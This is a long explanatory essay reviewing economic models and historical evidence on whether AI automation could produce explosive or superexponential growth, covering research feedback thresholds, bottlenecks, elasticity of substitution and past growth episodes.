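For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson argues that this loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer. Common explanations are that fewer children died, that schooling made each child more expensive and that parents' time became more valuable. People could still invest output in machines, but more output no longer led to more workers and researchers. Growth settled at a steady rate because the number of researchers kept rising about fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

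AI would restore the loop if output could buy digital workers and researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple test, in which growth is superexponential if

λ/β + returns to scale > 1

"Returns to scale" means the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by 1 percent. At present those inputs are mainly capital, which contributes about 0.33. Adding *λ*/*β*, which is 0.32, gives 0.65, so growth does not feed on itself. If money could also buy labour, and the only fixed input were natural resources, with a 5 percent share, the sum would be 1.27.

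Growth would still be superexponential with returns to scale as low as 0.7, so the result would hold despite fairly large errors. But the 0.32 figure describes human researchers over recent decades, and nobody has observed an economy in which money can buy labour in this way, so applying the equation to one is a long extrapolation.

Automating research while people still do everything else has a much less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if *λ*/*β* is one-third, this automation raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to only 0.5 percent a year.

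There could still be a long burst of faster progress first. They estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. They suggest the burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production.

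### Even odds, stated two ways

Besides buying digital workers and restoring the loop between output and ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu's case has a third driver, a one-time jump in output from rapid automation. If AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and can do practically unlimited amounts of them, all workers move to the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. In an example with moderately strong dependence between tasks, the abundance of everything else multiplies output by ten again, for a 100-fold increase in total. That is growth of 58 percent a year if spread over ten years, or 26 percent if spread over 20, which is just below the threshold for explosive growth. This argument needs neither full automation nor faster research, but "practically unlimited" is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at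 the time could run at most 100 million digital workers.

They then consider nine objections, including regulation and scarce resources, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the odds of explosive growth at about even, because the small chances that each objection is right add up. Five independent objections, each with a 13 percent chance of being right, would lower the probability to about half.

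Erdil and Besiroglu's odds of explosive growth are ambiguous. In the introduction, they give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. In the discussion, they give even odds of explosive growth if AI automates nearly everything. If near-complete automation has an 80 percent chance of happening, the odds in the discussion imply a 40 percent chance that both happen, while those in the introduction imply a 63 percent chance of explosive growth after automation.

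### When partial automation is enough

The models above mostly automate a whole activity at once. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, allow for partial automation in several activities that help one another. They use "explosive" to mean superexponential, and find that growth becomes superexponential when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

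Each *f* is the fraction of tasks AI does in goods production (*Y*), software research (*S*), hardware research (*H*) and all other research (*A*). Each *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that field. It is the inverse of the *λ*/*β* ratio above, so a low value means that research produces large gains. *β* is about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology.

To see where the terms come from, suppose that AI does 10 percent of tasks everywhere and that the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. AI labour depends on how much money people spend on chips, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficiently software uses it. The extra labour increases all three:

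- Production rises by 0.10 percent, which pays for 0.10 percent more chips.
- Software research effort rises by 0.10 percent. Dividing by 1, software becomes 0.10 percent more efficient.
- Hardware research effort also rises by 0.10 percent. Dividing by 0.2, chips become 0.50 percent better.
- Other technology improves by 0.10 / 3.1, or 0.03 percent. Better technology also leads to more investment in capital, so output rises by 0.05 percent.

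Together these raise AI labour by another 0.75 percent, which leads to a further 0.56 percent, and so on. The increases shrink towards zero and add up to about 4 percent. If the first round had added more than 1 percent, each round would have been larger than the one before.

| Where AI does a fraction *f* of tasks | Left side of the condition | Threshold for *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5*f* | 13% |
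| Software and hardware research | 6*f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software research only | *f* | 100% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because chips have improved very quickly relative to the growth in the number of people working on them, which is why *β* for hardware is only 0.2. But Trammell and Korinek point out that this calculation credits chip researchers with any progress that came from other industries. If half of the progress came from elsewhere, *β* would be 0.4, and the thresholds would rise to about 20 percent everywhere and 40 percent for hardware research alone.

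Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The left side of the condition is then about 1.32. Software contributes exactly 1, so the 5 percent automation in other sectors takes the model over the threshold, mostly through hardware. If *β* for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. The six-year result also depends on full automation of software research, which Davidson and colleagues assume. They say that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough.

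This literature comes from a small group of people. Korinek co-wrote this model, the review with Trammell and the AI GDP estimate. Davidson wrote the 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, which also funded Erdil and Besiroglu's work. Their similar conclusions therefore partly reflect shared assumptions, such as the use of Bloom's estimates, and are weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

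### How well software research pays

The return to software research is one of the most important numbers in these models and one of the hardest to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the feedback within AI research into three measurable parts. Although Trammell and Halperin are among the co-authors, the paper reaches a more cautious conclusion, that the feedback does not yet seem strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computing.

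They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the common scale for AI models and benchmarks by Ho and colleagues. Their condition is

return to research × research effort gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

For the first part, they assume that research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms both triple each year, which makes the return 1. For the last part, they estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself if that gain raises research effort by more than 1 percent, so a full point has to raise it by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

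Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

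That comparison is uncertain because the 15 percent depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The 1.5-fold estimate is for small training runs, and another puts the rate at 2.5-fold for the largest runs, but both count only the first stage of training. The tenfold estimate includes improvements at every stage.

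| Yearly gain in efficiency of algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

The estimated 9 percent is only half the threshold if the gain is 2.5-fold, almost equal to it if the gain is sixfold, as Ho and colleagues found, and above it if the gain is tenfold. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point.

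Other corrections make the feedback look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it applies only to people's work. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI made that third four times as productive and nothing else changed, total research effort would rise by about 60 percent, or only 3 percent per point. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that labs use so much AI, which would lower the return to research. It seems more likely than not that AI research has not reached the threshold, but these data cannot rule it out.

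### Experiments need chips

Much of AI research consists of training small models to test ideas. In 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing went to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and most of the rest went to experiments. A lab with a hundred times as many virtual researchers but the same number of chips could think of more ideas and choose among them more carefully, but could not test a hundred times as many. Researchers have used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

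More computing may also be necessary to benefit from new algorithms. Gundlach and co-authors found that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, AI would stop improving without more chips, however capable the automated researchers were. But labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. Researchers who knew that the supply of chips was fixed might look for different improvements.

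The models with an economic loop partly answer this objection, since higher output pays for more chips. That loop is slower because someone has to sell the output and build the factories. Rapid progress in software alone could therefore run short of computing power before the rest of the economy could supply more.

### What counts as automating a task

Claude, Anthropic's own model, writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Using 80 percent for software research and 5 percent for the other sectors in Davidson and colleagues' condition gives a total of 1.12. By this calculation, superexponential growth should already have begun.

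The *f* in the condition is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, *f* equals the share of its research budget that goes to AI labour. If people's judgment and experiments take up 90 percent of such a lab's budget, its *f* is at most 0.1, even if AI writes nearly all the code.

No lab publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, that portion must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

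The count of automated tasks also depends on the starting date. Chip designers have used software for decades to do layout and checking that engineers once did by hand. If that counts as automation, hardware research may have passed the 20 percent threshold long ago without a singularity. Excluding it would require a clear rule for which kinds of automation count, and the budget share is the best candidate so far.

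### Have the labs sped up?

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor, and that this outcome "is not inevitable". Fortune reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. This does not imply an equal increase in progress, because AI makes it easy to write longer programs and to try things that were not worth doing before.

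Other measures are lower. In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR's earlier experiment with experienced open-source developers found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, and its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models released in 2025. This is clear progress on a part of research that people expected to be hard to automate, but the models are still far from replacing the researchers.

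*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI can improve rapidly without a self-sustaining loop, for example because baseline research productivity is high, so faster progress would not prove that such a loop exists. The loop can also pass the threshold at which it sustains itself before any acceleration is visible. When labs learn from one another, the industry as a whole can pass this threshold even if no single lab would on its own. A better test is whether each new model raises research productivity by a larger percentage than the one before, after allowing for extra staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for the data this test would need, such as research spending by type and experiments that measure how much each new model helps.

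Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might raise GDP only slightly at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI may improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while progress in nursing, sales or construction stays slow. In their model, the feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow capabilities. Growth in the whole economy also depends on how much each improvement carries over to other work, and they found little direct evidence about this. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over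 the next three years.

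## Modelling what slows the acceleration

The strongest argument for slow change is that AI could become superb at most tasks without raising total output much, because any essential tasks that improve slowly would still limit output. Economists call these tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. Jones points out that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide what to compute. Over that period the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted that.

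### Two tasks and one formula

Suppose every case at a law firm needs one day of drafting and one day in court, and the firm has enough staff for ten days of each per month, so it handles ten cases a month. AI that drafts 1,000 times as fast doesn't increase that number if the firm still has only ten days in court. If the people who did the drafting can also argue in court, the firm can handle up to 20 cases a month, however fast drafting becomes.

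Most businesses are more flexible than this. Better documents might settle some cases before they reach court, for example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero in the example above. If σ is 0.5 and the two tasks start out with equal weight, output compared with its starting level is

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of drafting and court work compared with their starting levels. If court work stays the same, ten times as much drafting raises output by 82 percent, 100 times as much raises it by 98 percent, and an infinite amount only doubles it. The limit disappears when σ reaches 1, where 100 times as much drafting would raise output tenfold.

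Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be one-third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, the gain is 19 percent (they report 18).

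The formula assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. Drafters, for example, never move on to court work. If they could all do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be much larger.

| σ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, if the workers move to other tasks |
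|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

Few accountants could quickly retrain as electricians, so the true figure for a given σ is probably between those in the last two columns. A gain of 78 percent would add 6 percentage points to yearly growth if it took ten years, and about 2 points if it took 30. After that, growth would again depend on the tasks that people still do.

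The results in the table also depend heavily on σ. Most evidence about σ comes from studies of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that supports an average of 0.3 and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

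Their other evidence is that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If extra computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. They combine official data on output, capital and labour with an estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade.

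No statistical agency collects that last figure, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

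The switch from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity by itself, because a firm makes it at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps getting better and the person hardly does. Jones and Tonetti express this as

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

For private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. The baseline of −0.1, which combines people's own improvement with everything else that affects productivity, contributes almost nothing.

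They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had never used them for any new task after 1950. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that firms spent hardly anything on them, so further improvements would have made little difference. By this logic, an AI system that can do a new kind of work matters more for growth than one that becomes 100 times better at programming.

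The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. Setting σ to 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the 87 percent to 57 percent. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That draft attributed "essentially all" TFP growth to automation. The result also depends on the definition used. Their answer in a February talk was around half, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary, *Past Automation and Future AI*.

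### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and research that drives the models of explosive growth. Research also speeds up automation in their model, which they run with two sets of numbers.

If AI follows past patterns, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For 75 years, the outcome is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 percent of tasks for good.

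In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nearly reaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the normal US rate, so its dates are already too early. It makes more sense to count from whenever the break with the past begins. The last weak links take about 40 years to disappear, so a break that began now would lead to a singularity in the 2060s.

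The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, but slides Jones presented in May have newer ones.

| Version | Extra income in 2060 if AI continues past patterns | Growth in 2040 if the economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 19% | Not simulated |
| March 2026 draft | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow simulation is closer to an explosion than its results for this century suggest. Its long-run growth rate is

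g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. With *n* at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. If Φ exceeds 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ that rises with σ. Using 0.5 instead of 0.3, and leaving everything else alone, puts Φ at 1.3. Their disagreement with the models of explosive growth is therefore mostly about how long the acceleration takes.

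### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas name five assumptions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

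They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", and there are precedents for slow automation. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks, and may even pay better.

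The assumption about spending can fail even if automation is fast. When a sector's products get cheap, its share of spending tends to fall, and so does its weight in GDP growth. Suppose automated sectors account for half of spending and grow by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 1 percent. Total growth is 15.5 percent. If falling prices shrink the automated share to a tenth of spending, total growth drops to 3.9 percent, even though the automated sectors still grow by 30 percent a year.

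The money would go instead to whatever is still scarce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described relational goods as products that people value partly because a human was involved. Live music and some kinds of care are plausible examples. Better technology would not remove this limit, because a robot could provide the same service and still not be an acceptable substitute. It is hard to know how much people would spend on relational goods if they were several times richer.

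Demand is a problem if AI moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who spend a smaller share. Firms that expect few customers have little reason to build factories. Part of today's demand also depends on high share prices, which Furman warns could fall. In principle, investment could replace consumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, even with no other improvement in technology. To grow that fast, the economy would have to concentrate production in the industries that help it copy itself. Someone would have to pay for years of machines that make machines before households benefited much. That is unlikely unless they are confident of future sales or a government wants the capacity for its own reasons.

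Weak links also make the economy more vulnerable to damage. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. With σ at 0.5, an infinite improvement in a task with a 2 percent share raises output by 2 percent, but losing 90 percent of that task lowers output by 15 percent. A short outage would hardly affect growth over a decade, but repeated attacks could slow it, especially if companies responded by keeping AI out of their most important systems.

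Research has weak links of its own, such as experiments, clinical trials and the choice of which questions to ask. If thinking makes up half of research and AI makes it infinitely productive, the formula with σ at 0.3 gives only 35 percent more research unless experiments also increase. Technology that had been improving by 1 percent a year would then improve by about 1.35 percent a year.

It is doubtful that all five assumptions have to hold. The fifth may not be necessary, since automating production alone was enough in Trammell and Korinek's models. The assumptions are also connected, since success at automating research, for instance, would make fast automation elsewhere more likely. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five would be 33 percent, but positive links between them would raise it. Moll and Imas's argument about the spending assumption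 is stronger, because goods have lost share of spending before when they became cheap, and a more capable AI would not obviously change that.

Moll has also bet on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that he and one other person put up $240,000 against $60,000 from three people who expect faster growth. The three win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they make money on average if the chance of that happening is above 20 percent.

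### Whether the past is a good guide to σ

Critics of the weak-links argument question both the value of σ and the choice of human tasks. Estimates of σ come from decades in which technology changed slowly and firms mostly fitted new machines into existing ways of working. A larger change might lead firms to reorganise their work. If courts accepted written arguments instead of hearings, the law firm's bottleneck would disappear without anyone building a robot to appear in court. In the formula, infinite cognitive work raises output by 19 percent if σ is 0.3, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

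The history of computers partly answers this. Firms have had half a century to reorganise around computers, and the computer share of income still fell. AI's share of GDP, by contrast, has so far risen even as prices collapsed. That could mean that σ is higher for AI, but it could also mean that AI keeps taking on new tasks or that investors are paying for capacity ahead of demand.

Dominic Coey makes a related objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to the January draft. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement earns the most. Coey also objects that the model treats AI research like any other research, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own development. Finally, Coey argues that AI may change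 numbers the model treats as fixed, such as how much new ideas benefit from old ones.

Leaving directed research out of the model is a serious omission, but high rewards don't guarantee quick results. Companies have had strong reasons to automate driving for two decades, but progress has been slow. Coey accepts that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them, and has not calculated how much faster growth would be if the model included directed research.

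Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will need people for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks almost all of his disagreement with Jones is about when general-purpose robots will arrive. He expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain after that.

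McCluskey is right that the historical data can't show a recent break, since they end between 2017 and 2023. But his own forecast relies on rapid progress at computer work extending to physical work. He cites progress in robot dexterity, but a robot that can fold a shirt in a laboratory is still far from being able to rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

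Even if σ is low, weak links slow growth only while they last. Davidson and his co-authors found that fast enough automation overcomes them, and Jones and Tonetti's own equations help show how fast it must be.

When machines take over a task, people can concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. If machines also improve fast enough for labour's share of income to stay the same, output per worker grows by roughly

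g = x / (1 − σ)

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This leaves out the baseline, which has been close to zero. With *x* at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, growth is 2.4 percent, about what the United States has had since 1950.

Output per worker therefore doubles in (1 − σ) times the time it takes to halve the number of human tasks. At the historical pace, that halving takes about 41 years. The table shows how quickly the number would have to halve for growth to be faster.

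| Growth in output per worker | Doubling time | Time to halve human tasks, σ = 0.3 | Time to halve human tasks, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 20 years | 28 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent would already need automation at about twice its historical speed. Growth of 10 percent would need four times that speed every year, because growth falls back when automation does. The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks and that there are enough machines for the automated ones. Spreading the same chips and robots over more tasks leaves fewer for each, which slows growth. But if machines eventually took over every task, labour would no longer limit growth and the formula would stop applying.

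The same relationship helps explain a result in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. In GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI automation, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. In Jones and Tonetti's data, 81 percent of tasks are automated, but growth is about 2 percent. Their figure includes every task machines have taken over since before 1950, while GATE's covers only the tasks AI takes over from now on. Automating 30 percent of the tasks humans do today would raise Jones and Tonetti's figure only from 81 to 87 percent. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, this automation would raise output by about two-thirds, which is almost 19 percent a year if it took three years and 2.6 percent a year if it took 20.

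### Measurements that would help to decide

The most useful number would be the pace at which AI takes over human work. Researchers could list tasks that people do now, including physical ones, and ask businesses every year who or what does them. Of 100 tasks, people would still do 92 after five years at the historical pace. If automation were fast enough for 10 percent growth, they would do about 71, and for 30 percent growth, about 40. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a survey well before they could with GDP, and a survey would be more reliable than asking ChatGPT to reconstruct how people worked in the 1950s. The list has to stay fixed, since adding tasks that AI has just learned would make automation look faster than it is. A task should count as automated only when AI does it without much human help.

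Spending data could narrow down σ. If the price of an automated task falls to a quarter while other prices stay the same, spending on it relative to other tasks should fall by half when σ is 0.5, by 62 percent when σ is 0.3, and not at all when σ is 1. Translation would be a reasonable place to look, because AI was already good at it before recent price cuts. Total spending on AI can't be used to estimate σ, since it also rises when people find new uses for AI. Companies that have reorganised around AI should be studied separately, to see whether they can substitute between tasks more easily than other companies.

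Data on wages and robot costs would test McCluskey's forecast. If human work remains the weak link, pay for electricians, carers and others whose work AI can't do should rise relative to the price of automated services. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, their hourly cost in ordinary homes and building sites should fall below the human wage soon afterwards. Laboratory demonstrations would not settle the question, nor would low prices in factories, where robots have worked for decades.

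## Checking the claim against past episodes of growth

History offers only partial tests of the claim that AI will bring explosive growth, because no economy has ever had machines that could do most human work. Estimates of world output over thousands of years help to show whether the growth rate has ever changed permanently. Steam, electricity and computers show how long a major invention takes to raise productivity, and by how much. Japan, South Korea and China show how fast an economy can grow when it can copy what others already know, while wars and oil discoveries show what else can produce double-digit growth. Ireland's figures for 2015 show how far GDP can jump with almost no change in the underlying economy.

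### World output over thousands of years

World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, far faster than it did for most of history. According to Davidson, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the next about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking by the same factor, growth would have reached 30 percent around 1940.

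Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the old loop between people and ideas into a testable prediction. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, so population should have grown at a rate proportional to its size. Kremer's figures fit this fairly well until about 1960:

| Year | Population, millions | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
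|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Population sometimes fell in the years in between, as it did during the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more people at the start later grew faster. This comparison is useful support because it does not depend on the shape of the curve over time.

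David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar model to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks. Without the shocks, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero. If *B* is above zero, growth is superexponential and output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the updated Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same year. Roodman does not expect this to happen, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of data suggest.

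The single curve fits recent history badly. After the 40-year doubling of output that ended in 1900, a *B* of 0.55 implies doublings of roughly 27, 19, 13 and 9 years. The actual doublings listed in *Hyperbolic growth* took 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. World growth had almost caught up with the curve by 1975, then fell behind again. Roodman also found that output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of simulations that used only earlier data, so the Industrial Revolution was faster than the curve would predict.

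In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That extrapolation has already failed, because annual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and the growth rate had halved by 2020.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into separate eras instead. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time under industry is heading towards 6.3 years. A new era begins when a small, fast-growing activity becomes most of the economy. For example, if an activity makes up 1 percent of output and grows 3 percent a year while the rest grows 0.1 percent, it will overtake the rest after about 160 years. Total growth hardly changes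 until late in that period.

Hanson calculates that output would double every one to three weeks if the next era sped up growth as much as earlier ones did. This estimate extrapolates from only a few transitions, and the model has since predicted growth poorly. Its doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of almost 12 percent a year, but world growth has stayed near 3 percent.

The data may be too poor to choose between one curve and several eras. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Small errors in the population estimates can also change the growth pattern. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.06 percent a year from then to 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead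 of 170 million, the second rate falls to 0.03 percent and the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but replied that growth after 1500, when the data are better, sped up over several centuries rather than in one jump. In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mainly tests whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman also agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which may all be over.

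Growth has certainly accelerated sharply at least once. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, points out that US income per person is now only about 100 times the level at which people starve. Income has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870. If it had also grown that fast before then, Americans would have been at the starvation level around 1790, and nobody could have survived in 1700.

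Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that another acceleration is plausible whether past growth followed one accelerating curve or came in separate eras. That is true, but the last fifty years without acceleration count against the single curve. If growth comes in separate eras, steady growth is what people would see shortly before a new era, and also what they would see if no new era ever came.

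### Two percent a year in the richest countries

The record of the leading economies is shorter but much more reliable. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, for a total rise of about twentyfold. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's list of technologies Americans adopted in that time, including electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

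Growth staying at 2 percent through earlier inventions could mean that any single technology matters little in an economy with thousands of them. It could also mean that growth would have slowed without those inventions, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. In the second case, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at 2 percent, which would be valuable but wouldn't stand out in the statistics.

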